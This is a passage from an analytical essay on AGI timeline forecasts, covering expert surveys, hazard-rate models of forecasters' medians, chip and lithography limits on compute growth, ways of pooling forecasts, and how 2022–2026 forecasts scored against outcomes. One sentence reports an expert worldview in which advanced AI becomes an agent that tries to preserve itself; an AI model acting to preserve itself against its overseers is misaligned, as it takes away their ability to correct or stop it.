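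LEAP's experts showed little sign of dividing into an early camp of AI company staff and a late camp of academics and economists. Such a division would make the apparent size of each camp depend on whom a survey invited. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, using much the same scenarios as LEAP.

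| Group | Chance of slow progress, middle half of answers | Chance of rapid progress, middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17% to 60% | 7% to 20% |
| AI industry and policy | 17% to 60% | 5% to 20% |
| Superforecasters | 30% to 66% | 5% to 15% |
| Public | 20% to 60% | 5% to 25% |

Economists and AI professionals gave almost the same ranges. On average, economists put the chance of slow progress at 39% and superforecasters put it at 45%, a difference of six percentage points, while the middle half of economists' answers spans 43 points. Karger and colleagues list among their main findings that people disagree much more within groups than the groups do with each other.

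Under the two-peak rule, two equal groups produce two visible peaks only if they are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, the difference between the groups accounts for half of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation), so two peaks require group membership to explain more than half of the variance in people's dates. Profession explains far less than that. The camps could still cut across professions, with early and late economists as well as early and late engineers.

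Karger and colleagues also separate each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. They ask for a low, middle and high forecast, fit a probability curve to each person's answers, and use the rule

total variance = average variance within each person's curve + variance between people's average forecasts

They then divide both parts again, by whether the variation arises within an AI scenario or between scenarios. For economic growth around 2030, individual uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance and disagreement for 16%. For the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, disagreement accounts for 40%. So economists who disagree still have curves that overlap heavily, as Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did in 2023.

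These percentages don't carry over directly to AGI dates. The table shows that the economists disagree about AI, but disagreement about its pace accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in their growth forecasts for around 2030. This is because those forecasts change little from one scenario to another, with medians of 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. The LEAP analysis by Murphy and colleagues is a better comparison for AGI dates because it included forecasts of AI progress itself. It attributed about half of the variation to disagreement.

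The sample may also be missing much of the early camp. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They acknowledge that people with the most extreme expectations of rapid progress may be absent. The scenarios could also hide differences among people who expect slow progress, because someone who expects far less than the "slow" scenario describes still has to choose it. Bouchard made this complaint about LEAP's version.

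### Ord's single shape

In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should have "broad timelines", a probability curve with an early peak and a long right tail. He thinks the debate between short and long timelines is mostly the wrong one to have. Equally well-informed forecasters continue to disagree, so he argues that anyone with a narrow range must assume the others are very unlikely to be right. Many forecasters already have broad curves. In a set of leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

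If most people's forecasts are shaped roughly like Ord's curve, the camps may partly consist of people describing different parts of it. Someone worried about being unprepared talks about the peak, because AGI within a few years would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. A more cautious person can look at the same curve and also be right that AGI is more likely to take 10 or 20 years than just a few.

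Kokotajlo's curve is a good example because he is closely identified with early dates. When his median was 2030, he gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI during the current American presidential term and 35% during the next. That left 37% for the years after January 2033, beyond the early camp's range. Alexander allows for the other side's view more deliberately. He gives a 25% chance of AGI after 2045, partly because some smart people think such dates are possible and partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

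Ord also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30 years. Now many people with supposedly long timelines say 10 or 20 years. Erdil's current forecast would have counted as short by the earlier standard.

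This is a persuasive account of the forecasters Ord describes, but it is partly advice about what people should believe, and not everyone follows it. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, which leaves almost no probability for later dates.

### The case for real camps

Forecasters' probability curves can overlap even when the forecasters disagree strongly. Kokotajlo's curve with the 2030 median gives a 76% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037, while LEAP's typical expert gives about 20% by 2039, allowing for the chance that AGI never comes. The first forecast is equivalent to odds of roughly three to one in favour and the second to four to one against, a thirteenfold difference. LEAP's stricter threshold surely explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The two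 forecasts would support very different decisions about whether to prepare for AGI this decade.

The table also looks more divided if it includes only forecasts known to date from 2026. Kokotajlo, Metaculus, the 103 authors, Lifland and the 59 people who work on AI risk all have medians of 2034 or sooner. Both LEAP groups have medians of 2047 or later, and only Ord's falls in between. This is the best evidence for a gap, and it could mean that the older forecasts in the middle are out of date. But both late medians come from one survey that used an unusually demanding definition, and the individual panelists' medians in that survey could fall anywhere.

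A defender of the two-camp view can also argue that disagreement about dates is part of a broader disagreement about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and identified two worldviews by looking for beliefs that tend to go together, such as that AI will have no goals of its own and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In one worldview, AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the other, advanced AI becomes an agent that tries to preserve itself.

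However, beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into two groups. Taller people tend to weigh more, but most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. Field also asked when people *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it. The closest question to a forecast was whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.9, academics 3.2 and people in industry 2.9. The sharpest contrast is therefore between safety researchers and everyone else, not between companies and universities. Even that difference is about one standard deviation, half of what the two-peak rule requires, and there were only about ten safety researchers.

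The evidence therefore favours one wide, lopsided spread of dates over two separate groups. People disagree enormously about when AGI will arrive, but the medians fall throughout the supposed gap, and the demanding wording of a few questions explains much of the late end. The question isn't settled, because few of the 2026 forecasts fall between 2035 and 2047 and nobody seems to have tested the individual answers for a dip between early and late dates. The LEAP panel's answers would be the best ones to test, since the panelists all answered the same question in the same few weeks of 2026. A clear dip between their early and late medians would be much better evidence for two camps than anything published so far.

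## Why middle dates shift easily

The two-camp claim also has a stronger version, in which people with middle dates soon move to earlier or later ones. This could be true even if people's medians are spread across the whole range, because the argument for it is about the shape of each person's probability curve. If computing power and research staff can't keep growing at their present pace much past 2030, the chance of AGI in any one year should drop around then. A median after the drop falls among years that each have little probability, so a small change of belief can move it a long way.

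### Running out of chips and researchers

Dwarkesh Patel made a short version of the argument in his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which gives 2032 as his date for AI that learns on the job. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. Patel argued that limits on chips, electricity and even the size of the economy rule out that pace after this decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements. He concluded that the yearly chance of AGI then "craters".

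Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, quantifies the slowdown in the organization's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. The world's computing power for AI has been roughly tripling each year, partly because of a shift that companies can't repeat. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes all the leading AI chips, until recently used most of its advanced production lines for phones, but AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. Once their share has doubled, further growth will need new factories. These need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

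Todd thinks that even with ASML working flat out, world chip production may grow by only 20% a year from 2029. Chips also become about 30% more efficient each year, so computing power would grow by a factor of

1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56

or a little over 50% a year. The ninefold increase that now takes two years would take about five. Todd's own estimate is that two years' worth of AI progress would take three to five years.

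Research staff are the other limit. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so keeping a steady pace takes more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would give it 300,000. Todd expects growth in the number of researchers to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace them by then. If growth in both staff and computing power slows sharply, he thinks progress that now takes two years could take five to seven.

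Growth in computing power could slow even before chip factories reach capacity, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five years. Investors also want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. On the old trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment moves this to about 2035.

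Growth in AI computing power has already slowed somewhat. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown because buyers rushed to get chips in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's total AI computing power will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines.

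How much would this delay AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to answer this for METR's task lengths. They assume that task length depends on training computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computing power. From 2019 to 2025 both task length and computing power grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions,

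future growth in task length = future growth in computing power × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in computing power)

with growth measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally. If computing power goes from tripling each year to growing 1.56-fold, its growth on this scale falls by about 60%. A task length that doubles every 4 months would then double about every 10.

Whitfill and his co-authors applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. They also tested one of their model's predictions on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but had different amounts of training. Task length rose with computing power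 at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the top, and they call this evidence limited.

Recent history fits the rule less well. METR's doubling time shortened from about seven months to four after 2024, while growth in new computing capacity was slowing. Todd offers a possible explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computing power in 2024 and now uses most of it, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Now it can grow only as fast as the total. If that is right, much of the speed-up since 2024 came from another shift that companies can't repeat.

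### Can money remove the limits?

Todd himself raises the main objection, that AI may soon earn enough to pay for more factories and power plants. He puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled annually for over four years. If that growth continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion around 2030. TSMC, by comparison, has invested only about $150 billion in the last five years. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could also afford two or three times the current price.

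The lithography machines cost even less relative to what depends on them. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that making the chips for one gigawatt of data centres takes about three and a half of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which together cost about $1.2 billion. He put the cost of the finished data centres at about $50 billion, so chip buyers could pay several times as much for the machines without changing the total very much.

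Still, he doubted that money could raise production quickly. An EUV machine needs mirrors and moving stages accurate to about a nanometre, and the specialists who make them take years to train. The supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. He expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year to a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

ASML's plans soon overtook that forecast. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise its capacity of around 65 standard EUV machines a year by 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Its chief executive said that suppliers, including the mirror maker Zeiss, weren't the constraint, and that supply would fall short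 of demand in 2027 and 2028. The first part of a new plant won't open until 2029.

So demand has moved this limit by a year or two. But chip production depends on all the machines in use, and each year's output adds only a fraction to that total. Dylan Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300. If they started with 275 and ASML followed its plans, the number in use would grow by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. If output then stayed at 110 machines a year, growth would be about 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, close to Todd's 20%. Chip production could grow somewhat faster than the number of machines, because newer machines print faster. But it would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to keep computing power tripling annually, and ASML has announced nothing near that rate.

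Investors may also lose patience. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year and concludes that speeding it up further would require dramatic economic changes.

AI could also get around the limits by doing the research itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rejects the view that automated researchers would soon run out of chips for their experiments. In his reply to Dwarkesh Patel's essay, Kokotajlo roughly agreed with Patel on when AI would manage a small business's taxes. But he gave even odds of AI learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated coders to speed up the rest of the research. Whitfill and his co-authors assume no such speed-up, and say that their model holds only until one begins.

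Neither objection supports the late camp. If money or automated research keeps progress fast, the yearly chance of AGI stays high after 2030, which makes middle dates more plausible and harder to shift.

### One forecaster's median

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a hazard rate of 3% a year after that. The chance that it still hasn't arrived n years later is

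55% × 0.97ⁿ

One forecaster gives a 45% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 3% chance in each later year if it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it still hasn't arrived is 55% at the end of 2030 and falls to 50% after about three years, so her median is the end of 2033. A second forecaster agrees about the 3% but gives only a 32% chance by the end of 2030. His probability that it hasn't arrived starts at 68% and takes about ten years to fall to 50%, so his median is the end of 2040. They differ by 13 percentage points about 2030, and their medians are seven years apart.

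The size of the gap depends on the hazard rate they share. The table gives the number of years from the end of 2030 to each median.

| Hazard rate after 2030 | 45% by end of 2030 | 32% by end of 2030 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years | 6.0 years | 4 years |
| 3% | 3.1 years | 10.1 years | 7 years |
| 2% | 4.7 years | 15.2 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 9.5 years | 30.6 years | 21 years |

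Few people can tell whether they think something is 32% or 45% likely. A forecaster who expects a severe slowdown can therefore move her median by a decade without noticing much change in her opinion.

It also moves if she changes nothing at all. A 45% chance over the four years from 2027 to 2030 is a hazard rate of about 14% a year. Each of those years that passes without AGI removes some of her most probable dates, and her median moves about five years later:

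| If AGI has not arrived by the end of | Her median becomes |
|---|---|
| 2026 | end of 2033 |
| 2027 | end of 2038 |
| 2028 | late 2043 |
| 2029 | late 2048 |
| 2030 | late 2053 |

By the end of 2028 she is about to join the late camp, even though her views haven't changed. In practice she would also learn from AI's progress, which could move her date either way. But this example is the strongest argument that middle dates don't last. If the hazard rate falls sharply around 2030, then by 2031 either AGI will exist or someone like her will have a late date.

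Her curve still has only one peak. She gives 2031 a 1.65% chance, 2032 a 1.6% chance and 2047 a 1% chance, so the probability per year declines from 2031 onwards. For it to rise again, the hazard rate would have to grow proportionally faster than the remaining probability shrinks. A hazard rate of 3% would have to rise to more than about 3.1% the next year. That is a small increase, so someone who also expected a series of new chip factories in the 2030s, or a new approach to AI, could reasonably draw a low second peak.

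A shared slowdown can leave few medians in the years just after it begins and more in later years, even when forecasters' views are evenly spread. For example, 100 forecasters might give chances of AGI by the end of 2030 that range evenly from 0% to 100%, and all expect a 3% chance in each later year if AGI has not yet arrived. Fifty of them would have medians by the end of 2030. Only 8 would have medians in 2031–2035, followed by 10 in 2036–2040, 11 in 2041–2045 and 13 in 2046–2050. The remaining 8 would fall in 2051–2053, with 2053 the median for someone who sees no chance of AGI before 2031.

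The medians have a tall early peak and a low late one, even though opinions about 2030 are evenly spread and every individual curve falls steadily after 2030. A shallow dip in a survey's medians therefore wouldn't prove that people hold two distinct views of AI. The two peaks here don't support the two-camp claim either, because real forecasters have different hazard rates, and those differences would blur the low late peak.

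### A crowd's median

A crowd's median can also be unstable if its members really do form two camps. Suppose the members' median dates form a bell curve in each camp. The early camp is centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the late camp on 2047 with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the early camp's share falls from 55% to 50% to 45%, the median of the whole crowd moves from 2032.7 to 2034.9 to 2040.3, so it shifts by more than seven years when 10% of the crowd switches camps.

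How far the median moves depends on how many answers lie close to it. With equal camps, only about 5 people in 100 name a date between the start of 2034 and the start of 2040. If five members of the early camp switch to the late camp, the median moves past about five answers, which are spread over more than five years. If the same people's dates formed a single bell curve with the same overall spread, moving five people from the early end to the late end would shift the median by little more than one year.

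A crowd's median can swing widely for at least two reasons. Few members' forecasts may lie near the middle, so that a small number of changes moves the median a long way, or most members may have changed their minds. We can't tell from the swings on Metaculus which is the cause, because its combined curve could have the same shape in either case.

The middle date depends as much on how forecasts are pooled as on who makes them. To compare methods, suppose that each person's probability curve is the same as their camp's bell curve. AI Impacts and Metaculus both average people's probabilities. An organiser could instead average people's median years, or take the geometric mean of their odds.

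| Early camp's share | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2032.7 | 2037.7 | 2034.4 |
| 50% | 2034.9 | 2038.5 | 2034.9 |
| 45% | 2040.3 | 2039.4 | 2035.4 |

Averaging years or odds gives a much steadier date, but does so by assigning a high probability to years that hardly anyone in the crowd finds likely. Averaging the camps' years at every percentile, not just the median, produces a bell curve with a 68% chance of AGI between 2035 and 2042. The early camp gives those years less than 1% and the late camp gives them 15%, so the average of their probabilities is about 8%. The geometric mean of odds gives an 83% chance for 2032 to 2037, compared with 9% from averaging probabilities.

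Averaging probabilities gives the curve that most faithfully represents the views of a group like this one, but it also gives the least stable median. It would be sensible to publish the curve, or the average chance of AGI by 2030 and by 2050, and accept that the median will shift.

### Todd's three scenarios

Real forecasts show little sign of the collapse that makes these examples so unstable. Todd's essay divides the future into three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development. He gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI transforms the world within the next few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which progress starts to slow after 2029 but AGI still comes before 2036. The last 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI gets much better at well-defined tasks but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

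The median falls inside the medium scenario, where people who expect "AGI by 2030 or much later" would least expect it. It is around the middle of 2031 if the fast scenario ends with 2029, or in spring 2032 if that scenario runs to the end of 2030. Both dates are at the late edge of the early camp's range.

Todd's essay says that the yearly chance of AGI "decreases substantially" if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, but the probabilities he gives his scenarios barely reflect this. He gives the fast scenario, with AGI between October 2026 and the end of 2029, a 40% chance, which works out to 14.5% a year if AGI hasn't already arrived. The medium scenario, from 2030 to 2035, gets half of the remaining 60%, or 10.9% a year on the same basis. If the fast scenario includes 2030, the yearly chance rises slightly, from 11.3% to 12.9%. If the yearly chance were 3% from 2030, the medium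 scenario would get only 10%, a third of what he gives it, and his median would be at the end of 2035.

Two other forecasts have the same feature. Scott Alexander's probabilities on Astral Codex Ten imply a hazard rate of 5.6% a year from 2028 to 2034 and 6.1% from 2035 to 2045, although he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and counts it as a reason for later dates. The Metaculus curve from July 2026 implies about 14% a year between its 25% and 50% points and 11% between its 50% and 75% points.

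How far the rate should fall depends on how much progress slows. Suppose that a year of progress at today's pace carries a 14.5% chance of reaching AGI. If two years' progress takes three to five years, as Todd expects when growth in computing power slows, the chance per calendar year falls to 6% to 10%. If growth in research staff slows too, it falls to 4% to 6%. These rates are not negligible, and at 5% a year the two forecasters above would have medians four years apart instead of seven.

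Todd's 10.9% is higher than any of these, so he must expect something to offset the slowdown. His description of the medium scenario suggests it is the automation of coding. If AI is close to automating coding by 2029, even slow progress could complete that automation in the early 2030s, and AI might then speed up the rest of the work. That is reasonable, but it implies a much less steep drop after 2030 than the rest of his argument suggests.

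Dwarkesh Patel's date has a similar problem. If the chance of AGI drops to 3% a year after 2030 and his median is the end of 2032, he must give it about a 47% chance by the end of 2030. But in the same essay he found it hard to see how AI could learn on the job within the next few years. A gentler fall in the yearly chance would fit his date better. He later called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" in the subtitle of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), which suggests he doesn't expect the chance of AGI to be low in the 2030s.

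Todd says that his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If he moved 25 points from the last group to the fast scenario, his median would be in late 2028, which is firmly in the early camp. If he moved 25 points the other way, it would be in late 2037, a middle date, assuming a hazard rate of 5% after 2035.

Mood also seems to affect the forecasts of whole groups. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes finishing a video about why experts had moved their dates later, just as many of them began moving their dates earlier again. In late 2025 people complained that AI agents were too unreliable to use, and within two months programmers were handing them whole projects. Yet Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks had been rising at a fairly steady pace since September 2024. Wiblin concludes that the mood changes somewhat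 independently of the technology.

Early and late dates have shifted too. Kokotajlo's early date for an automated coder moved by more than a year within three months, and Erdil's late date became 18 years earlier in 17 months. If anything, late dates have moved the most, measured in years.

### Why a date that moves can still be right

A middle date can be a reasonable forecast, rather than a mistaken compromise between two views that people will abandon once they think harder. Suppose a forecaster expects to find out during the coming year whether AI can greatly speed up its own research, and considers both answers equally likely. She will give AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2030 if it can and 15% if it can't. In both cases she expects a hazard rate of 3% afterwards.

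Her chance today has to be the average of the two, 42.5%, which puts her median in 2035. Within a year, her median will be either 2029 or 2048. She knows she will abandon 2035, but it is still the correct median for what she knows now, because choosing either of the other dates today would mean claiming to know the answer already.

A forecaster is making a mistake if she can predict which way her estimate will move. If she expects next year's evidence, on average, to raise her probability of AGI by 2030, she should raise it today. Revisions that nearly all go the same way are therefore a better sign of error than large revisions in both directions.

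The jumps also look less serious when one scores the whole forecast. Suppose the curves of the pair who gave 45% and 32% by the end of 2030 have the same shape before that date, as well as the same hazard rate after it. Under the logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses, the woman who said 45% outscores the man who said 32% by ln(45 ÷ 32), or 0.34, if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If it arrives later, he outscores her by ln(68 ÷ 55), or 0.21. Both margins are smaller than the 0.69 that a forecaster gains by doubling the probability on the correct date. By this measure their forecasts are rather similar, even though their medians are seven years apart.

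## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

Nobody can check most AGI forecasts yet, because their dates are still years away. But many of the same people have also forecast test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries. A good number of those forecasts can now be checked, and most of these were too low or too late.

### Test scores and revenue

The oldest of these forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal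 standard by 2025, and experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

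A group that expected AGI much sooner forecast test scores more accurately. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people had made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
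| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's forecasts were close on most of the tests but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But the bolder respondents assumed threefold growth, and even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, that would have produced only $19 billion.

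The gap between forecasts and results widened in 2026. Todd (2026) scores his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He made many of his own as a LEAP panelist.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
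| Software task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

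Other sources mostly support these figures. Epoch AI reports the same FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, and the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 97.6% on the hardest version of the test. Todd's claim to have been more bullish than most is clearly true of his forecast for 2030 but harder to reconcile with his forecast for 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the Forecasting Research Institute's experts a median forecast of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and someone who expected 55% by 2027 would probably have forecast more than 32% for the end of 2026.

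Todd says AI reached the three-hour task length in April. METR published the measurement, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on 8 May, while LEAP's Wave 8 survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, so AI had almost reached both with more than seven months left in the year.

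Todd has a stake in the finding that nearly everyone underestimated progress, and he chose which forecasts to score. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. The finding makes that essay look better. He does report his own errors, including two formal forecasts that were far too low. He had assumed a pace between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued. He also reports that his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

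He reviews *AI 2027* favorably, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, by the estimate of the AI Futures Project, which wrote it. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it. The scenario's revenue figure, however, was too low.

### A famous problem, 28 years early

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2000, mathematicians offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One of them, Alain Connes, called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

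In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) gives an account of the work. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The researchers in the survey had expected to wait about thirty years, but it took less than two.

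Their answer was odd even before AI proved it wrong. The same survey put HLMI, machines that do every task better than people, at 2042. Together, the two dates imply that machines would outdo every mathematician for twelve years without solving a single famous problem. That is possible, but probably few respondents had it in mind. They more likely answered each question separately. The miss is a good reason to trust their HLMI date less, but it doesn't show that this date is also 28 years too late.

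LEAP's experts were less far off. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

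That was a reasonable expectation at the start of 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes results from that January, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was proving minor conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the problems the model attempted turned out to be an exercise from China's 2012 team selection test. Nine months later, OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems.

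In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy had done better with a much cruder method. He noted that computers had beaten people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would beat people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that it now looks conservative.

The researchers' forecasts about software have held up better. Grace and her co-authors reported that in 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Today's coding agents can easily build one.

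### Missed dates and an ordinary economy

Some forecasts were too early, and the best-known of these came from people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The only correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The Ledger grades all three as misses. Because it selects the most prominent predictions, one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

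Todd considers the company leaders only slightly too optimistic. In his experience, what they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months. If that ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, AGI that a leader says is two years away would take two to six years. Counting from late 2026, a six-year wait would end around 2032, still at the edge of the early camp.

The fourth miss dates from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. People who expect AI to change work slowly have long argued that a job involves more than its most visible task, and they were right in this case.

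They have also been right about the economy so far. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment. But he and most other forecasters, including many who expect AGI soon, had predicted that, so it is only weak evidence against the early camp.

Better evidence for the late camp comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on the kinds of tasks Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data center about as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They had trouble identifying which findings mattered, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

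The test also showed the limits of benchmark rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on the test's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. One possible reason is that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

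Epoch AI's standard is high, and one research group's tasks may suit AI less well than most office work does. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he used a definition that requires AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged that Fable "almost" met it. Fable built six games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, but it still fell well behind people in other areas. He also noted that his definition excludes most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

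### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

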